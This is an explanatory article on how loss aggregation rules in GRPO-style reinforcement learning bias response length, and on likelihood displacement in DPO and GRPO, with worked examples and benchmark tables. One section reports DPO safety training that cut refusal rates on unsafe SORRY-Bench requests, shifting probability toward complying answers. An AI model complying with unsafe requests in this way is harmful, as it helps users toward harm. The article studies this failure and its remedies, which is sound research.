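In supervised fine-tuning, the training data fix the length of every response, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the responses. If the loss weights a response by its length, the model can therefore change the weights by writing more or less. The original version of GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has a loss of this kind. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several replacements and disagreed about which of them are biased.

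### GRPO step by step

The model first writes a group of G responses to one prompt, often 16. A program then scores each response, usually with 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

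The score doesn't show which tokens made an answer right or wrong, so GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. The term for token t of response i is

φᵢₜ = min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so moving ρ beyond that range in one round doesn't improve the objective. At the start of a round ρ is 1, and the gradient of the term is A times the gradient of the token's log-probability.

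The last step is to combine the terms into one number, which training then raises. With Tᵢ for the length of response i in tokens, the main rules are:

- Sequence average (original GRPO): (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ φᵢₜ
- Token average: (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ φᵢₜ, where N is the total number of tokens in the group
- Fixed-length normalisation: (1/GM) Σᵢ Σₜ φᵢₜ, where M is a constant, such as the maximum length allowed

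DAPO, an open training system from 2025, popularised the token average, which *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also uses. Fixed-length normalisation comes from Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

### Two wrong answers of different lengths

Suppose a group contains two correct answers of 300 tokens each and two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The table gives the weight of a single token in ten-thousandths, with M set to 2,000.

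| Rule | Token of a correct answer | Token of the short wrong answer | Token of the long wrong answer | Wrong answers' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence average | 8.3 | 25 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Token average | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 65% |
| Fixed length | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 65% |

The sequence average gives the two wrong answers the same total weight, so it penalises each token of the long one a tenth as much as each token of the short one. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a rule has to weight all tokens equally to push equally hard against both answers as wholes. Because the sequence average pushes against the long answer only a tenth as hard, training can shift probability from short wrong answers to long ones. Among correct answers, the sequence average favours short ones.

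One formula covers both effects. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, worked out what happens on average when an update divides each response's contribution by its length. Leaving out clipping and the division by the standard deviation, the result for a single prompt is

expected update = H∇J + ∇C

J is the probability of a correct answer, and its gradient ∇J is the direction training should follow. H is the average of 1/T, where T is the response length, and C is the covariance between 1/T and the reward. The second term is the bias, which raises C by making correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

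*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard prompts should therefore make responses longer overall, since most responses to them are wrong. The formula alone doesn't imply this. If 1 response in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the 15 wrong ones has an advantage of −0.26, so the pressure to shorten correct responses has the same total weight as the pressure to lengthen wrong ones.

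In some tasks, good responses are longer than bad ones. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a model to list every object in a crowded image. A response that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Averaging the loss over each sequence then gives each token in the longer response a tenth of the weight of a token in the shorter one, which pushes the model to report fewer objects.

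GSPO, a relative of GRPO, also divides by response length, but through an exponent. It uses a single probability ratio for the whole response and raises it to the power 1/T, where T is the response's length. Differentiating that power puts a factor of 1/T in front of the gradient. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies each response's term by its length to cancel this factor.

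### Dr. GRPO

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning, and the model's answers grew longer as training went on. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggested that the sequence average caused part of this growth, which many people had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

Dr. GRPO corrects GRPO in two ways. It divides by a constant instead of by response length, and it no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the relative weight of prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With 16 responses per prompt, a prompt with one correct answer has 48% of the total weight of a prompt with eight correct answers under GRPO, but 23% under Dr. GRPO.

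Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward rose, but once the reward began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. A comparison on a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining gave similar results.

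This is good evidence that GRPO's loss makes wrong answers longer, but weaker evidence that dividing by length is the reason, because Dr. GRPO changes two things. The main benefit was fewer wasted tokens rather than more correct answers. Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a record for its size at the time, but this doesn't show that the new average raised accuracy.

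Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping, and found the same bias in all five. The textbook form of PPO sums over tokens, but these implementations divided by response length, some of them since before GRPO existed. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

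Removing the bias doesn't always change a result. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only wrong ones. The sequence average should shorten outputs in the first case and lengthen them in the second, which might have distorted the comparison. The accuracy trends stayed the same when the comparison was repeated with Dr. GRPO's correction.

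### The token average and Balanced Aggregation

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, argue that the token average has a bias of its own. If k of the G responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one has −√(k/(G − k)). Multiplying by the number of responses of each kind gives √(k(G − k)) for the correct ones and the same number with a minus sign for the wrong ones, so the two sides balance. But the token average also counts each response once per token. The objective is therefore proportional to

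√(k(G − k)) × (T₊δ₊ − T₋δ₋) / N

where T₊ and T₋ are the average lengths of correct and wrong responses, and δ₊ and δ₋ are the average token terms with the advantage taken out. Wrong responses are usually longer, so they count for more. In the four-response example the average lengths are 300 and 550, which gives the wrong answers 65% of the weight.

Huang and colleagues group Dr. GRPO with the token average, although Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. Within a single group this makes no difference to the balance, as the table above shows, because both rules weight all its tokens equally. Between groups, the token average gives less weight per token to prompts with long responses if N is counted separately for each prompt, whereas fixed-length normalisation does not.

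Balanced Aggregation takes the token average separately over correct and wrong responses, and then weights the two averages by the number of responses:

(k/G) × (mean φ over tokens of correct responses) + ((G − k)/G) × (mean φ over tokens of wrong responses)

In the example, each token of a correct answer has a weight of 8.3, and each token of any wrong answer has a weight of 4.5. The correct answers together have half the total weight, and the wrong answers have the other half.

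Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris, for 500 steps with each rule. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with eight responses to each question. In the table, "accuracy" is the average over the eight responses, and "best of 8" is the share of questions with at least one correct response. "Peak" is the highest score during training, and "final" is the score at the last step.

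| Data and model | Rule | Peak accuracy | Peak best of 8 | Final accuracy | Final best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sequence | 35.78 | 48.21 | **34.46** | 45.98 |
| | Token | 35.95 | 48.69 | 33.64 | 44.34 |
| | Balanced | **36.34** | **48.96** | 34.24 | **46.27** |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | Sequence | **49.47** | 59.90 | 44.81 | 55.22 |
| | Token | 48.76 | 60.58 | 43.60 | 56.08 |
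| | Balanced | 49.28 | **60.86** | **46.95** | **58.61** |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sequence | 34.05 | 46.97 | 31.72 | 43.60 |
| | Token | **35.39** | **47.68** | 32.92 | **45.27** |
| | Balanced | 34.23 | 47.50 | **33.19** | 44.43 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | Sequence | 48.12 | 59.50 | 46.14 | **57.30** |
| | Token | 48.42 | 60.53 | 43.49 | 55.57 |
| | Balanced | **48.79** | **60.94** | **46.40** | 55.50 |

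Balanced Aggregation had the best score in 10 of the 16 comparisons, and each of the other rules was best in three. The token average did better on three of the four measures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Polaris. Balanced Aggregation came last once, on the final best-of-8 score for Qwen3-1.7B trained on Polaris.

Its advantage is mostly in final accuracy. Averaged over the four settings, its peak accuracy is 42.2%, almost the same as the token average's 42.1%. Its final accuracy is 40.2%, compared with 39.3% for the sequence average and 38.4% for the token average. These gaps are small, and the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary between repeated runs.

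Huang and colleagues also report that the token average's loss drifted far above zero during training, while the other two losses stayed close to zero. They take this as confirmation of the bias, but the drift follows largely from how the averages are computed. When the probability ratios are near 1, each token term is roughly equal to its advantage. The advantages then cancel under the sequence average and Balanced Aggregation, but not under the token average if wrong responses are longer. The drift shows that the lengths differ, but doesn't by itself show that the model learns less.

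### Which models suit which rule?

According to Huang and colleagues, the token average suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the sequence average suits Qwen3-1.7B. They attribute this to response lengths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's response lengths vary a great deal, which makes the sequence average perform worse, while Qwen3-1.7B has a larger gap in length between correct and wrong responses, which makes the token average perform worse. The explanation is reasonable, but their table only partly supports the pattern. The token average beats the sequence average on six of eight measures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but each wins four for Qwen3-1.7B.

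A larger comparison found that the effect depended instead on whether the model had already been tuned. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, tested many reinforcement learning techniques one at a time on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used both base versions, which had only been pretrained, and versions that Qwen had already tuned to follow instructions and reason. The token average worked better than the sequence average on the base models but made little difference on the tuned ones. However, reinforcement learning raised the tuned models' accuracy by only about 2% in the study's baseline runs, which left little room for one average to outperform the other.

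The study's own recipe, Lite PPO, also combines the token average with a reward normalization that subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Lite PPO outperformed both GRPO and DAPO, which suggests that many of DAPO's other components matter less than their number implies, at least when training starts from a base model.

### Long responses are noisy

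Dividing by length, as the sequence average does, does have a benefit, because it reduces the noise that long responses add to the gradient. A response's gradient is a sum of one term per token. If these terms are roughly uncorrelated and equally noisy, the variance of the sum is proportional to the number of tokens. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, checked this by generating 128 responses to one mathematics question with Qwen2.5-7B. They found that the squared distance between a response's gradient and the average gradient grew in proportion to length.

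The noisiest responses therefore contribute the most noise to the gradient under Dr. GRPO. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as accepting higher gradient variance in exchange for less bias.

He and colleagues looked for a rule with neither problem. They treated each response's gradient as a separate measurement of the same true gradient, with variance proportional to its length L. The standard statistical answer is to weight each measurement by the inverse of its variance:

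weight of response i = (1/M) × Lᵢ^(−α) / Σⱼ Lⱼ^(−α)

He and colleagues called this method Delta L normalisation before renaming it VL Norm. Setting α to 1 gives the lowest variance, while setting it to 0 makes the method the same as fixed-length normalisation. For two responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens, using 1 instead of 0 reduces the noise by about 43% relative to the size of the gradient.

The paper describes the rule as unbiased for every α because the weights always add up to 1/M, but this is doubtful. With α = 1 the weights are proportional to 1/L, so within a group they have the same ratios as under the sequence average. The long wrong answer still gets a tenth of the penalty per token.

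The proof assumes that a response's expected gradient doesn't depend on its length. Although the average gradient over responses of all lengths equals the true gradient, the average over only the 1,000-token responses generally doesn't. For example, if a model uses one method in long answers and another in short ones, the gradients of long and short answers favour different methods. Because they make the same assumption, He and colleagues treat GRPO's bias as a change in the size of the update and not in its direction. A change in direction matters more, because common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a change in size.

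VL Norm can still work well. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 86.6% accuracy after 1,000 steps of DAPO. With VL Norm in place of the token average, it reached the same accuracy after 375 steps and finished 4.6 points higher. The benefit of less noise may have outweighed the harm from bias.

### Why no rule has both properties

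In July 2026, Ding, Zhang and colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. An update is unbiased if, on average, it points along the true gradient of the expected reward. It is length-invariant if a response's length doesn't affect how much the response counts. According to Schwab, the paper studies whether the two properties are compatible for different classes of policy, and relies on explicit assumptions about which policies the model can represent, called realizability assumptions.

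A simple case shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a model can adjust the probability of every possible answer to a prompt independently, and a rule weights every token of an answer by w, which may depend on the answer's length. Let S be the gradient of the answer's log-probability and R its reward. The expected update is then the average of w(R − J)S, while the true gradient is the average of (R − J)S.

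The expected update equals c times the true gradient only if (w − c)(R − J) has the same value for every answer. Otherwise, the update would shift probability between answers in a way that the true gradient does not. All correct answers have the same R − J, so they must have the same w. The same holds for wrong answers. An unbiased rule must therefore give equal weight per token to a correct answer of 100 tokens and a correct answer of 1,000, which gives the long answer ten times the total weight. A length-invariant rule must give them the same total weight. No rule can do both unless all correct answers have one length and all wrong answers have one length.

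The assumption of independent control matters because a model with a single adjustable parameter can only move back and forth along one line, so a length-invariant update that moves it the right way is proportional to the true gradient. Real language models lie between independent control and a single parameter, because their answers share parameters.

The calculation also helps to assess the competing claims about bias. In a large group, fixed-length normalisation and the token average give every token the same weight, while Balanced Aggregation uses one weight for correct answers and another for wrong ones. All three therefore give an update in the direction of the true gradient for that prompt. The sequence average does not, and VL Norm does so only when α is 0.

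The bias that Huang and colleagues found in the token average gives correct and wrong answers unequal weight, but it doesn't change the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so raising the probability of correct answers is, on average, the same change as lowering the probability of wrong ones. Giving one side more weight therefore changes only the size of the step. Any benefit from Balanced Aggregation presumably comes from less noise in small groups, from clipping, or from different weights on different prompts.

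### When a biased update does harm

A biased update can still improve the model if it points in roughly the right direction, but Schwab gives an example in which it makes the model worse. A model produces a wrong answer 10% of the time, a short correct answer 10% of the time and a long correct answer 80% of the time. The wrong answer and the long correct answer are both 100 times as long as the short one. Dividing by length makes the short correct answer's advantage outweigh everything else, so that answer gains probability, mostly at the expense of the long correct answer. But about 18% of the probability that the long correct answer loses goes to the wrong answer, and overall accuracy falls.

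Accuracy falls only when the difference in length is extreme. With these starting probabilities, the long answers must be at least 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also tried 1,176 different starting probabilities. None produced a harmful update when the length ratio was 10 or less, and about 13% did when it was 100.

Schwab then ran full training on a small artificial decision process with a starting score of 0.855. After 512 attempts, the length-normalised update had lowered the score by 0.004, while the ordinary update had raised it by 0.021. Giving each type of task its own baseline, which is closer to what GRPO does, didn't prevent the early drop. But by 8,192 attempts, the length-normalised update had reached 0.971 and the ordinary one 0.955. The length-normalised update also finished with the higher score at half and at twice the original learning rate. Its average score over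 the whole run was lower than the ordinary update's at the lowest learning rate and higher at the other two.

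## Rewarding the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer

The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) depends on the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt only through the gap between their log-probabilities, so training can lower the loss while making both answers less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement.

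For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[(log π(y⁺) − log π_ref(y⁺)) − (log π(y⁻) − log π_ref(y⁻))])

Here π is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is its probability under a reference model, usually the same model before DPO. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant.

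The formula comes from RLHF, where training maximises reward minus β times a KL penalty. The exact solution π multiplies each answer's reference probability π_ref by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. DPO assumes that people prefer one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward). Both answers to a prompt have the same Z, so it cancels, which is convenient because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that this cancellation also removes any incentive to keep the overall level of the probabilities right.

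Suppose that DPO changes a model as follows, and that the starting model is the reference.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred answer | −1 | −3 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −2 | −8 |
| Gap | 1 | 5 |
| Probability of the preferred answer | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the rejected answer | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| Probability of all other answers | 0.50 | 0.95 |

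With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. It would fall by the same amount if the preferred answer had stayed at −1 and the rejected one had fallen to −6. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the answers in the other 95% are good or bad. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a model minimises the DPO loss, it will still do so after the probabilities of all the training answers to a prompt are scaled down by the same factor and the remaining probability is spread over other answers in any way.

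### From "No" to "Yes"

Several teams had noticed that DPO often makes preferred answers less likely. They blamed limited model capacity, training on many examples or tokens at once, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first. Razin and colleagues gave the first full account, and showed that displacement can occur without any of these. In each run, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt asking whether it agrees with a statement, with a single token for each answer. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

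| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "No"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
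| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants differ only in capital letters or a leading space. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In these runs, it was catastrophic when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Displacement also occurred in models without prior supervised fine-tuning.

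This happens because of how a model computes probabilities. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and has another list for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its list and the hidden embedding, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

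In an invented example, each token has two numbers, one for how negative the word is and one for how common it is. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but "Yes" rises, partly because the step favors less negative words and "Yes" is the least negative of the three.

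### Which pairs cause it

The same reasoning extends to long answers. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculated that one small DPO step changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to

|g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. If g⁺ is (1, 1) and g⁻ is (3, 1), the step g⁺ − g⁻ is (−2, 0), which lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and the rejected one's by 6, as in the first table. The preferred answer can fall in this way only if g⁻ is longer than g⁺, so similarity between the answers isn't enough by itself.

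Jian and colleagues also state that the preferred answer's probability never falls by more than the rejected one's. This is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell by 0.96, while the probability of "No" could have fallen by at most about 0.01.

Razin and colleagues derived a similar quantity, the CHES score, which is easier to compute. It replaces each gradient with the sum of the hidden embeddings along the answer, H⁺ or H⁻:

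CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

A high score predicts that the preferred answer will become less likely during training. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by score and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. Preferred answers became more likely in low-scoring groups and less likely in high-scoring ones, with larger drops at higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict these drops. The theory behind the score describes only the immediate effect of training and treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable, so this test is a better reason to trust the score than the theory is.

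A single training step can be misleading, however. When Kim, Bai and colleagues took one step on one pair, the preferred answer became more probable, and they saw widespread falls in the probability of preferred answers only with many pairs. Jian and colleagues followed a whole training run on a small Qwen model and found that the probability of the preferred answers rose at first and then fell.

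### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues next used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, the model wrote two answers and another model judged whether each was a refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, the researchers marked it as preferred. If both or neither were, a reward model chose between them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training.

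The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. The two refusals had similar meanings, like "No" and "Never", and lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other. Some of the lost probability went to answers that complied with the request. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain why the models refused less often. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also reduced the refusal rate.

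This is clear proxy failure, but it doesn't show that displacement is usually harmful. Developers have used DPO successfully for years, and the exact wording of a preferred answer matters little if the model gives an equally good one. Im and colleagues found that much of the fall in probability comes from a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst token in a typical answer fell by about 10, making it some 22,000 times less likely. The preferred answer's probability is therefore an imperfect proxy too, since one such token makes the whole answer very improbable even if the model has many other ways to say the same thing.

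The damage is easier to see on tasks with a right answer and in long runs. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 44.3%. DPO then reduced it to 35.4%, slightly below the original model's accuracy. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 chose the trained model's summaries over the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% also became less likely in every later epoch.

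A bad answer can also become more likely when the preferred answers do. Jian and colleagues trained a model on right and wrong answers to 11 × 12. The right answers became more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but the model's most likely response before training, which they had left out of both sets, also became more likely.

### Protecting the preferred answer

A simple remedy is to add an imitation term, −λ log π(y⁺), which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, weighted by λ. In the first table, this term grows by 2λ while the DPO loss falls by 0.18, so the total loss rises if λ is above 0.09. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the fall in refusals.

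Imitation has a drawback if the preferred answers in the dataset are worse than what the model could write itself. Im and colleagues instead penalise changes in the combined probability of the two answers, so that one answer can gain only the probability that the other loses. They adjust the probabilities for length and call the method N-DPO. The table compares it with DPO plus imitation and with DPOP, which penalises the model when the preferred answer falls below its starting probability. The win rate is the percentage of answers that an AI judge preferred to GPT-4's, corrected for length. The benchmark column gives the average change in points on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

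| Method | Mistral-7B, win rate | Mistral-7B, benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B, win rate | Llama-3.1-8B, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2 | – | 18.8 | – |
| DPO | 23.7 | −2.8 | 21.7 | −3.3 |
| DPO + imitation | 20.1 | +3.9 | 4.1 | +0.5 |
| DPOP | 18.2 | +0.8 | 15.9 | +1.4 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | −1.0 | 25.0 | +3.0 |

N-DPO has the highest win rate on both models, and on Llama it also has the best benchmark scores. Its win rate there is 15% higher than DPO's in relative terms, although the paper's abstract states more than 20%. Imitation has the best benchmark scores on Mistral, so the choice of method depends partly on what the developer values. On Llama, imitation falls so far below the starting model that poor settings may be partly to blame.

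Jian and colleagues propose bilevel training, which also relies on imitation. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on good answers, and an outer loop runs DPO with a penalty for moving away from the inner loop's result. Another term penalises the model when g⁻ is longer than g⁺, which is the condition that allows the preferred answer's probability to fall. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 49.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 50.5% to 54.4% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. The method also won more comparisons than DPO on UltraFeedback, but these models are very small.

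*ACPO* (2026), a method for models that process images as well as text, weakens the push against the rejected answer. The earlier gradient example suggests that the amount of weakening must be chosen carefully. Multiplying g⁻ by 0.45 would make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, but a factor above 0.5 would make both less likely, and a factor below 0.4 would make both more likely.

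### Filtering out similar pairs

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues also tried training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates more than the imitation term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Filtering therefore meant discarding at least 85% of the data. That may be too much for tasks with a wider range of prompts, and they did not test filtering on general instruction following. DPO on a set of human-labelled answers from many different models avoided the problem without filtering, presumably because those answers were less alike.

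In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue against discarding difficult pairs. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on pairs whose answers have clearly different quality ratings, then uses ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the remaining pairs. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs were in this remaining group. MixDPO beat DPO on three AI-judged benchmarks when training started from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

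This is compatible with filtering by CHES score, because two answers can be equally good and completely different. When Pang and colleagues trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, results got worse as the two answers' ratings got closer. Displacement could explain this, but so could unreliable labels, since a small difference in rating may be an error. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them as comparisons to guide the search for better parameters instead of applying a DPO-style loss to them.

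### Replacing the KL penalty

Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. This penalty is the average of t log t over the reference model's answers, where t is an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. When the penalty covers every possible answer, it is lowest if the two models match. But the DPO loss is the same if the penalty covers only the answers in the training data. For a single answer, t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The best solutions to this narrower problem therefore leave every training answer with at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward.

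The alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. This function is nonconvex (its graph doesn't curve upwards everywhere), whereas earlier versions of DPO with other penalties assumed convexity. In the new loss, β is divided by t for each answer, so the penalty becomes stronger as a preferred answer becomes less likely.

In the Reddit experiment, SquaredPO's win rate against the original model was 50.8% after one epoch, 50.6% after two and 51.0% after four. Preferred summaries still became less likely, but by much less than under DPO. SquaredPO prevented most of the damage from long training but did not make the model noticeably better than the original. Stopping DPO after one epoch would have worked just as well.

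### Wrong answers that are nearly right

GRPO raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones to the same prompt, though it doesn't use fixed pairs. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested GRPO for displacement. For each mathematics question, the researchers sampled eight responses, applied one GRPO update, starting from the original model each time, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses. For some questions, the correct responses became only slightly more likely, or less likely. Removing the penalties on wrong responses often made the gains several times larger.

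The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong responses that were nearly right. Some even had the right answer in the wrong format. In another example, a model had to count the odd prime numbers below 30. It listed the primes correctly and followed the right method, but then dropped 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token in that response equally, including those in the correct steps.

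Removing all penalties on wrong responses lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five mathematics tests from 41.1% to 39.8%. The proposed fix, NTHR, instead measures how strongly the penalty on each token of a wrong response would hold down the probability of correct responses, and reduces the penalty on the tokens where this effect is strongest. In five comparisons on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, NTHR's average scores were 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than GRPO's.

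These gains are unreliable because two of the five tests are very small. The largest gain, on Qwen2.5-3B, comes almost entirely from five more correct answers on a 40-question test, and the model scored lower than it did with GRPO on two of the three larger tests. The experiments provide stronger evidence for the cause of displacement than for the benefit of the fix.

*ANCORA* (2026) gives a complementary explanation. The ideal update would spread the penalty over all possible wrong answers, but GRPO concentrates it on the few it sampled. This also suppresses the probability of correct answers that resemble those few. However, accuracy needn't fall when particular correct answers become less likely, because others may become more likely.

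### The collapse of search agents

Deng, Li and colleagues reported a much more serious case in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (December 2025). They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions by writing search queries, reading the results and searching again if necessary. With plain GRPO, training collapsed within 300 steps on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the reward fell to zero.

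The probability of correct responses was an earlier warning sign than the reward. In one run, the probability stayed flat at first and then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120, while the reward kept rising. After about step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and the reward started to fall. The models eventually produced random, meaningless text.

Search makes displacement worse because a wrong final answer often follows a good first query. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. The penalty for the wrong answer therefore also discourages these good queries. The search results are also unfamiliar text, which lowers the probability of whatever the model writes next. Improbable tokens have larger gradients, as in supervised fine-tuning, so each fall in probability makes the next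 penalty more disruptive.

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a loss term when an update makes part of a response, such as a search query or the final answer, less likely. The term applies only to the tokens that became less likely, and only in responses with an advantage of zero or more. A weight of 0.01 delayed one model's collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a weight of 0.2 kept training stable for at least 500 steps.

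The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering tests.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO + LLDS | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 0.312 | 0.360 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.336 | 0.441 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.350 | 0.480 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.396 | 0.483 | 22% |

The 3B base model tended to search only once. A variant that gives less protection to the final answer encouraged it to search more and raised its score to 0.440. That is 41% higher than GRPO's score, although the paper reports a gain of 45.2%.

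The GRPO scores come from an earlier project's best saved models before collapse. This is fair, but it means part of the gain probably comes from being able to train for longer. The success of LLDS is good evidence that preventing falls in probability prevents collapse, but weaker evidence that displacement is the root cause, because a term that resists such falls also limits how far each update can change the model.

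## Scoring answers only as right or wrong

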